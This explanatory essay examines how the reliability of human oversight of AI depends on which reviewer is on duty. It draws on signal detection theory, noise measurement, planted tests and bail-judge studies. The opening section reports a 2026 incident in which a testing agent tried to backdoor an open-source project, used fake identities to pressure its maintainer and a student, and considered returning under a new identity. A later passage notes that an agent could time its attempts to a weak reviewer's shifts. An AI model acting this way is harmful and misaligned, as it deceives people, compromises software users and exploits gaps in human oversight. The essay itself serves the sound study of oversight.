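# How much human oversight of AI depends on who is on duty

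## What a human check on AI is, and why the person matters

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, with the power to stop or change it. Radiologists correct reports drafted by AI, software maintainers accept or reject code from AI agents, and safety officers look through records for signs that a system has begun to fail. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields have come to see it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

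A reviewer is a person whose job is to do this checking, and a check is one occasion on which a reviewer approves, rejects or corrects something. Reviewers differ from one another, get tired and go off shift, so the protection they give an organisation may vary with the roster, meaning the people who share the job and the schedule of their shifts.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the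 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, a network scanner called myNetwork, and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

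Reuters (2026) later traced how the refusal came about. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had applied for more than 20 internships without getting one and was looking for open-source projects to help with when he found the malicious change. He posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong, and Demir said they made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it. He held to his view, and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused the change without Demir.

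That uncertainty affects how reassuring the outcome is. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that somebody must assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Nobody had assigned Demir to such a role. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that it depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

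### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

An older case raises the same worry about a much simpler machine. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer in the bunker at Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to evaluate such reports. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

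Petrov told The Washington Post in *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999) that he decided in under five minutes, partly on a guess. His training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, but the system reported only five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have detected missiles below the horizon. He also knew that the authorities had rushed the system into service. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert seemed suspiciously clear because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of verification, and he put the odds that it was real at 50-50.

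Petrov was on duty by chance, according to *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004). He normally worked as deputy head of an analysis department and was standing in for a friend that night. But he was an unusual stand-in, because he had written the instructions for the technical staff and, according to *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), had helped to design and install the facility.

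Stanislav Petrov's answer about what his colleagues would have done changed over time. In 2004 he told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently, since nobody else in the country had faced the situation. In 2013 he told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. The others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, he said, and he believed they would have raised the alarm. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. His earlier answer is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

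How much depended on Petrov's decision is also disputed. He told The Washington Post that the alert had already reached the general staff automatically. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, says in Associated Press' *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015) that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before striking back anyway. The case is therefore poor evidence that one man prevented a war. It is somewhat better evidence that a different officer might well have reported the same machine output to his superiors as genuine, though even that rests on one event and one man's memory of it decades later.

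### Approval, live monitoring and review afterwards

Checks on AI take three common forms, which differ in when the person comes in.

One form of check requires a reviewer to approve an action before it takes effect. This is normal in software, where a proposed change (a "pull request") waits until someone with authority over the program merges it. The maintainer of myNetwork did this kind of check. Reviewers can have a lot to check. Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside the company, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Hospitals do something similar when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is usually an expert in the subject or the person responsible for whatever the action would change, and often has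 other work.

Live monitoring lets the system act while a person watches and can step in. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, who may work with a team in a control centre where automated warnings draw their attention. In AI testing, evaluators and their security staff are responsible for live monitoring, but the institute had not set it up in July 2026. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, after behaviour that had begun on 25 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute now plans to have a language model examine the agents'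 actions as they happen, SC Media reports. People would then not have to watch constantly, but if the model only flags an action, someone still has to decide how to respond.

Review afterwards comes too late to stop an action but can prevent the next one. After the institute shut down its exercise, it reviewed the full set of runs using automated transcript scanning and manual expert analysis. In the hospital example of Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in a system's accuracy. On the basis of patient reports, a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the model.

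The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight of a running system is the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. The form of the check matters as well as its timing, because it determines what the reviewer sees. Wang, Wen and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

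A reviewer who approves only the final result sees only the last of many steps. Someone watching live has the contrary evidence on the screen, but mixed in with a lot of other material. Someone who reads the record afterwards can in principle find everything, but Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they believed no human or model reads that much in one pass. An AI model annotated the records in this study. The sample contains only failures, so the figures describe how failures unfold but don't measure how common they are.

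### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and automation bias

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous AI outputs that they stop, and their false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly stop. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad. If they stop 15 of the bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones, their catch rate is 75% and their false-alarm rate is 5%. Because bad outputs are rare, fewer than one in four of the reviewer's 64 objections are right, which makes the job discouraging to do all day, even for someone who does it fairly well.

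Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. A higher catch rate also doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is more skilled, because it can come from greater sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad outputs from good ones, or from a lower threshold, which is how much suspicion the person needs before objecting.

The terms "catch" and "false alarm" are easy to confuse in Petrov's case because the machine's output was itself an alarm. He made a catch because he stopped an output that was wrong. If the missiles had been real, which he thought was as likely as not, the same decision would have been a false alarm on his part. A single success also reveals little about a reviewer, since someone with a catch rate of only 50% would still get a case like Petrov's or myNetwork's right half the time.

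Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", rather than checking whether it is right. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested score was wrong, whatever their level of experience. EDPS also cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used an algorithm to estimate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the algorithm.

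Even an attentive reviewer may feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles specialised data, or may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Rules can also discourage overriding. According to the BBC, the Soviet protocol required the duty officer to decide on the basis of the computer readouts and gave the radar operators, who saw no missiles, only a supporting role. An officer who strictly followed that rule would have relayed the false alarm.

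Automation bias lowers the catch rate. Reviewers can also trust a machine too little and override accurate outputs, which raises the false-alarm rate.

### Three ways in which a check depends on the person

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective reviewer needs the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. An organisation can build much of the power into the system, for instance as a working stop button. The other three depend far more on who is on duty and what state that person is in.

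Oversight depends on who is on duty partly because people who check the same kind of material differ in lasting ways, which is called between-reviewer variation. Petrov's civilian education and his knowledge of how the warning system worked are examples. The check had the benefit of both whenever he was on duty, and only then.

The same person also checks differently from hour to hour and from day to day, which is within-reviewer variation. Demir had a moment of doubt while two accounts were telling him he was wrong. If he had stopped there, the same student with the same skills would have withdrawn a correct warning. Boredom can also affect how a person checks. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseeing a fleet of vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Petrov remembered tedious 12-hour shifts in front of the screen, according to WGBH's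 *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). It is impossible to tell whether tiredness played any part in 1983, because the sources disagree about when in his shift the sirens went off. WGBH puts them at the start, while Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, puts them after several quiet hours.

Information and expertise can also be lost when one person replaces another. At a handover, the outgoing reviewer passes on responsibility, but some of the information may not reach the next reviewer. A substitute may know the system, the case or the team less well than the usual reviewer. Petrov was a substitute who knew the system exceptionally well, but planners cannot count on that when they draw up a roster. The July 2026 incident suggests how an AI agent could exploit such a gap. AISI found that the agent considered returning under a new identity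 after Demir publicly challenged it. A maintainer who had followed the dispute might have recognised the approach, but a colleague who took over that morning without reading the thread would have seen a new contributor with a plausible change.

These causes call for different remedies. Training and selection address lasting differences between people, shorter shifts and lighter queues address changes in one person's performance, and a better handover procedure addresses information lost between people. A single failure rarely shows which cause was responsible. If a reviewer misses a malicious change at four in the morning while covering for a colleague, any of these causes could have contributed, so sending the reviewer on a training course may not fix the problem.

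### What a check that does not depend on the individual would look like

A check is independent of the individual if its catch rate and false-alarm rate stay within a stated range regardless of who on the roster is on duty, what time it is, how many approvals that person has already given, and how recently they took over. The worst end of that range also has to be acceptable, because a roster of people who approve everything would be consistent but would catch nothing.

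A roster's average catch rate can hide how much depends on who is on duty. If four of five reviewers catch 90% of malicious changes and the fifth catches 40%, the average is 80%. An agent that makes one attempt at a random moment faces that average, but one that keeps trying for a day and a half may well meet all five reviewers. If it makes one attempt on each, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%. Bringing the fifth reviewer up to 90% would lower that chance to 41%, which is a large improvement but still too high for anyone to rely on human review alone against a persistent agent.

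Even if reviewers differ, a technical barrier that blocks the dangerous action would keep the outcome steady, and a second layer that catches what a tired reviewer lets through might too. If Dvorkin is right that the Soviet leadership would have waited for the radars, such a layer existed in 1983, and Petrov's being on duty mattered less to the outcome than to his own check. At myNetwork, Demir acted as the second layer, though nobody had arranged for him to be there.

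## How to measure dependence on the reviewer

To measure how much its oversight depends on who is on duty, an organisation has to estimate each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. It then has to work out how much of the difference between reviewers comes from the reviewers themselves, and how much from luck or from the outputs each one happened to see. The methods come mostly from psychology and statistics, and most are older than AI oversight.

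### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory models how people pick out a faint signal from a noisy background. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for AI oversight, where the signal is an error by the AI system. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

In the simplest version of the model, each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, on a numerical scale. Impressions of good outputs follow a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of bad outputs follow a curve of the same width around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance between the two curves is the reviewer's sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell good from bad, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision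 Making* (2019) explains. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds their threshold, k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

Suppose two reviewers are equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones (both have d′ = 2) but use different thresholds. The first has a threshold of k = 1, catches 84% of bad outputs and wrongly stops 16% of good ones. The second has a threshold of k = 2, catches 50% of bad outputs and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 bad ones, the first reviewer stops about 17 bad outputs and 156 good ones, and the second stops about 10 bad outputs and 22 good ones.

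According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the better threshold depends on how common bad outputs are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If 2% of outputs are bad, the first reviewer's threshold is best when a miss is 49 times as serious as a false alarm, and the second reviewer's is best when a miss is about 7 times as serious. If an organisation never tells its reviewers how serious a miss would be, each has to guess, and their catch rates will differ with their guesses.

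We can also calculate a reviewer's sensitivity and threshold from observed rates. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the standard formula for sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate and Z is the inverse of Φ. A reviewer who catches 75% of bad outputs with 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.3 and a threshold k of about 1.6.

Benk and Miller measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves and call it c, which equals k − d′/2. In their experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their c was lower by 0.19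 to 0.34, depending on the design. People who used the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation kept about the same threshold as people working alone. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no different.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the results are weak evidence for Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are just as susceptible. The participants' threshold also concerned the theme, not the AI's mistakes, so a lower one does not mean a higher catch rate. But a shift of this size would matter in a real check. If the first reviewer's threshold rose from 1 to 1.34, their catch rate would fall from 84% to 75%. Two online experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the theory to a task closer to a reviewer's job, confirming or rejecting information that an AI system had extracted.

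The simple model assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful if some bad outputs are obvious and others are well hidden. In that case the formula can give different values of d′ for the same person at different thresholds. A reviewer's sensitivity also varies with the type of error. A maintainer may have a high d′ for sloppy code and a low one for a deliberate backdoor, and an agent that disguises its work lowers d′ for every reviewer.

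### Four sources of variation

Suppose reviewers give each output a suspicion score from 0 to 100 before they decide. The organisation wants some variation in these scores, because the outputs differ. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call the unwanted variation noise and divide it further.

| Source of variation | Term in *Noise* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case | None, since this variation is wanted | Everyone gives a hidden download a higher score than a corrected typo |
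| The reviewer | Level noise | One reviewer scores everything about 10 points higher than colleagues do |
| The reviewer's reaction to particular cases | Pattern noise | One reviewer is strict about network code and relaxed about documentation, and a colleague is the reverse |
| The occasion | Occasion noise | The same reviewer gives the same change 60 in the morning and 40 at night |

In Science Friday's *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), Kahneman used judges to explain three kinds of noise. Some judges are more severe than others, which is level noise. Some are harder on young defendants and others on old ones, which is pattern noise, the largest kind in quite a few situations. A judge also "is not the same in the morning and in the afternoon", which is occasion noise. In a check on AI, level and pattern noise make up the variation between reviewers, and occasion noise is the variation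 within a single reviewer.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, treats occasion noise as part of pattern noise, while *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate. Keeping them separate is more useful for a roster, because a rest break may reduce occasion noise but will not change what a person is habitually strict about.

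The parts add up as squares. Wahid and colleagues give the book's two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias here is the average error of the whole group, and pattern noise includes occasion noise. If level noise is 6 points and pattern noise is 8, system noise is 10, because the squares add (36 + 64 = 100). Getting every reviewer to the same average strictness would remove all the level noise but leave 8 points of system noise.

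Level noise corresponds roughly to differences in threshold. Differences in sensitivity are harder to see, because a reviewer with poor sensitivity may reject the usual share of outputs but choose the wrong ones. Their scores then have no level noise but a lot of pattern or occasion noise. Researchers can measure noise without knowing which outputs were bad, so it is easier to study than catch rates. But measuring noise does not reveal a malicious change that all the reviewers overlook, because their scores on it do not vary.

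### Agreement between reviewers

Organisations often ask how far their reviewers agree, since that too requires no answer key. The raw percentage is misleading when most outputs are fine, because two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

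A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are, and it can be low when they are rare. If two reviewers each catch 75% of bad outputs, wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 90% of a set of 1,000 outputs that includes 20 bad ones. Chance alone would give 88% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. If the same reviewers, with the same error rates, judge a test set in which half of the outputs are bad, their agreement falls to about 77% but kappa rises to 0.51. Two teams' kappas are therefore comparable only if bad outputs are about equally common in both teams' work.

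The same thing happens with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. Hesselberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, where they were on average 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. But the Foundation Dam also had the lowest intraclass correlation for a single reviewer, at 0.18 against 0.26 for the Kavli Trust, probably because its applications received such similar scores that even small disagreements made up a large share of the variation.

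Neither statistic shows who is right. Two reviewers who make identical mistakes have a kappa of 1.

### Study designs that separate the sources

The most direct design is to have every reviewer judge the same cases. Differences between reviewers' averages then reveal level noise, because no one had an easier batch. In a 1981 study, about 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three, according to a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend that organisations run this kind of exercise, which they call a noise audit, on their own staff. To audit its oversight of AI, an organisation would give every reviewer on the roster the same set of outputs and not let them confer. But reviewers who know they are taking part in an exercise may pay more attention than usual, so the results are likely to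 make them look better than they are in everyday work.

If each person judges each case only once, the design cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. A reviewer who gives one change a surprisingly low score may always be relaxed about that kind of change, or may have been distracted for a minute. Finding out which requires the same person to judge the same case again, after long enough to forget it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 33 radiologists who each read the same 60 patient cases four times, with two weeks between sessions. Each reading was under a different condition, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's history. This was a good way to measure the AI's effect on each radiologist, but it is less suitable for measuring occasion noise, since a changed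 answer could come from the changed condition. Measuring occasion noise would require at least two readings under identical conditions.

Real work seldom allows either design, because normally only one person checks each output. The next best option is to have a computer assign outputs to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then gets a similar mix over time, so lasting differences in how often they object must come from the reviewers. Economists have used the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges in this way. Without random assignment, comparisons can be badly wrong. For example, a senior maintainer who is the team's best reviewer could look like the worst if given all the risky changes, because they would probably reject more changes and miss more problems than their colleagues.

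A reviewer's record depends on their shifts as well as their cases. If one person always works nights, their record combines their skill, the effects of the hour and whatever the AI system does at night. The organisation can separate these only if people swap shifts, ideally at random.

The funders in the Norwegian study all matched applications to reviewers' expertise instead of assigning them at random. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average for the application, so someone who always scores a point too high looks the same in their analysis as someone who always scores a point too low. They attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers and 24.1% to the applications, with 55.2% left unexplained, and conclude that stable reviewer tendencies matter little. Because their measure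 ignores the direction of disagreement, the 3.1% is not an estimate of level noise, and it is not evidence that a roster's members are interchangeable.

### Why raw rankings exaggerate differences

Even with random assignment, reviewers' measured catch rates make them look more different in skill than they are. If five reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80% and each reviews 20 bad outputs, their measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 9 points through luck alone, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 20 points.

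The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each person's measured rate towards the group's average, and moves it further the less data there is about that person. Yu and colleagues use a version called empirical Bayes. They first estimate how much reviewers truly differ by taking the variance of the measured values and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Each person's estimate is then a weighted average:

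estimate = (σᵣ² × μ₀ + σ₀² × mᵣ) / (σᵣ² + σ₀²)

Here mᵣ is the reviewer's measured rate, σᵣ is its standard error, μ₀ is the group's average, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true rates. Suppose the group averages 80% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 bad outputs has a measured rate of 60% with a standard error of 11 points, and the formula gives an estimate of about 71%. If the same reviewer catches 120 of 200, the estimate is about 62%, because luck is no longer a good explanation for the low rate.

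Splitting the sample avoids a related error. Yu and colleagues tested whether weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. For comparison, they used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's skill without AI and the improvement with it, and found a strong, statistically significant relationship, with a slope of 0.357. But this method makes anyone who had bad luck on the unassisted readings look both weak and greatly improved. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant. An organisation can likewise rank its reviewers on half of their results and use the other half to estimate how good the lowest-ranked one is. If five reviewers all have a true accuracy of 80%, whoever comes last in the first half will still score 80% on average in the second.

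Shrinkage can partly hide a very poor reviewer, the person an organisation concerned with safety most needs to find. The formula assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, which they don't on a roster of four good reviewers and one very poor one. With little data, the correction will pull the poor reviewer's estimate up towards the others. A roster of five also gives only a rough idea of how much true rates vary. If someone's measured rate is very low, it's better to collect more data on that person than to rely on the corrected figure.

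### A roster of five

Suppose an organisation knew that the true catch rates of its five reviewers were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 30%. If each reviewer received 100 dangerous outputs, they would miss 5, 10, 15, 20 and 70 respectively. That is 120 misses out of 500, for an average catch rate of 76%. The last reviewer would account for 58% of the misses while reviewing a fifth of the dangerous outputs.

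The organisation therefore gains most by helping or replacing the last reviewer. Bringing that person up to the average of the other four would raise the whole roster to 87.5%. Making the other four perfect instead would raise it only to 86%.

The average also depends on who is on duty when dangerous outputs arrive. The roster's catch rate is the average of the reviewers' catch rates, weighted by the share of dangerous outputs each one receives. If the last reviewer receives half of all dangerous outputs and the others share the rest equally, the roster's catch rate drops to about 59%, even though each reviewer's own rate is unchanged. This could happen by accident, for example if the riskiest automated jobs run overnight and the last reviewer works nights. An agent that noticed when its requests were approved could also cause it on purpose.

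Signal detection theory can help explain why the last reviewer catches only 30%. All five reviewers could have the same sensitivity, d′ = 2, and differ only in threshold. The 95% reviewer would then wrongly stop about 36% of good outputs and the 30% reviewer fewer than 1%, and the remedy would be to agree on how much suspicion justifies an objection. But the last reviewer might instead wrongly stop 10% of good outputs, which together with a 30% catch rate implies a d′ of only about 0.8. This person would need training or different work. Because the catch rate is the same in both cases, the organisation has to measure false alarms to tell them apart.

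### Why ordinary work rarely reveals a catch rate

In practice, an organisation doesn't know these catch rates and can't work them out from its normal records of approvals and rejections. A manager can check the rejections to find out how many were justified, but an approved bad output looks the same on file as a good one until something goes wrong, and a well-made backdoor may go unnoticed for years. A reviewer who has correctly stopped 15 bad outputs has a catch rate of 75% if there were 20 bad outputs in total, but only 15% if there were 100. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate, since good outputs are plentiful and their authors tend to complain about rejections.

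Dangerous outputs may also be too rare to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 1,000 a month, that person sees about 12 dangerous outputs a year. Even if every miss came to light, a year's record would be weak evidence of how reliable the reviewer is, and by then they might have changed shifts or left.

For some errors, people also disagree about what the right answer was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose developer sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as the measure of fairness. It is unclear whether a reviewer at the company using the system has to accept that measure. Under a different measure, the same reviewer's decisions would produce a different catch rate. Expert judgement does not fully solve the problem, because experts vary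 too. Yu and colleagues took the average opinion of five experienced radiologists as the truth, which reduces the noise in the answer key but does not remove it. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, noise in the answers people had supplied was large enough to change the measured performance of both humans and AI systems, often by statistically significant margins.

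A planted test is a known error that someone adds to the stream of work in a way that has no real effect. It avoids much of this problem because the organisation knows what it planted. The organisation should record both whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether they stopped it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report from a research seminar, lists detecting erroneous outputs and overriding them as separate measures. A reviewer who notices an error but lets it pass needs different help from one who doesn't notice it. Planted tests measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error that the organisation thought to plant.

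An organisation also needs many planted tests. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 86%, so the true rate could be close to half or higher than that of most of the roster. To have an 80% chance of telling a 90% reviewer from a 70% reviewer at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation needs to give each about 62 tests. If reviewers check 50 outputs a day and one in 100 is a test, that takes about 124 working days, or roughly six months. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 199 tests each, which is more than a year and a half of work at that rate.

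Very weak reviewers are much easier to find. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors has a 95% chance of catching five or fewer of ten planted errors, while one who catches 90% has a chance below 0.2%. Ten tests per person would therefore probably have identified the last reviewer in the roster of five, though they could not have ranked the other four. For most organisations, finding very weak reviewers is more important than ranking the rest, since the last reviewer causes most of the misses.

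Measuring how one person changes from hour to hour multiplies the work again, because each condition needs its own tests. Detecting a drop from 90% by day to 70% at night in a single reviewer takes about 62 tests on each shift, so a five-person roster would need about 620. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) say that testing for compliance with the EU's AI Act involves a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. An organisation can run fewer tests if it pools all its reviewers' results to estimate the average effect of night work, but it then does not learn which of them night work affects most.

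## How much reviewers of AI output differ from one another

Few studies measure individual reviewers as they check a machine's recommendations, and most of those that do come from courts and radiology departments. The most detailed study is about bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places, an algorithm scores the defendant's risk and recommends one or the other, and the judge reviews the recommendation and can override it.

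### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple algorithm added up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The law let judges consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, so these outcomes, which the researchers call misconduct, are a fair measure of how well each judge decided.

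The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because misconduct rates depend on strictness as well as skill. A judge who releases only the safest-looking 70% of defendants should see less misconduct than one who releases 95%, even if both are equally good at judging risk. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. In signal detection terms, this holds the threshold fixed and compares sensitivity.

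The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the way cases were assigned. The court ran day and night with judges in rotation, so defendants were assigned to judges almost at random within each shift, and each judge on a shift saw a similar mix of people. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among those they released is close to the true rate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through all the judges' misconduct and release rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of risk-score cut-offs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates that the judges used.

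After correcting for luck, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of defendants, although that figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16% of released defendants. The 90% figure is the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

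The differences between judges also lasted over time. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period, the researchers used first-half results to predict second-half results, and the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Judges predicted to do one point worse than the algorithm did 0.69 points worse on average. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates are too noisy to rank individual judges reliably, so the study reports shares and group averages instead.

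Differences in priorities don't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge who cares a lot about violent crime and little about missed court dates would look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness.

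The 90% figure probably does not apply to other checks on AI. These judges were predicting what a stranger would do over the following months, mostly from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, whereas a software maintainer can test code by running it. The study also measures the combined effect of all a judge's decisions, so it doesn't show how often judges caught the algorithm's mistakes. It seems more generally true that people with the same job, information and right to override can differ so much that some improve results by overriding and others make them worse.

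### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues looked for explanations by separating the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, and the others lowered it by 1.5.

The better judges would have been hard to identify from their records. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested eight characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

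The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, and the two models performed almost equally well. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information in the file helped the first group and misled the second. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race.

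Weaker judges also reacted more to recent events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually a person a different judge had let out, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change detectably. Some of what looks like a lasting difference between reviewers may therefore be a difference in how steady they are from one shift to the next.

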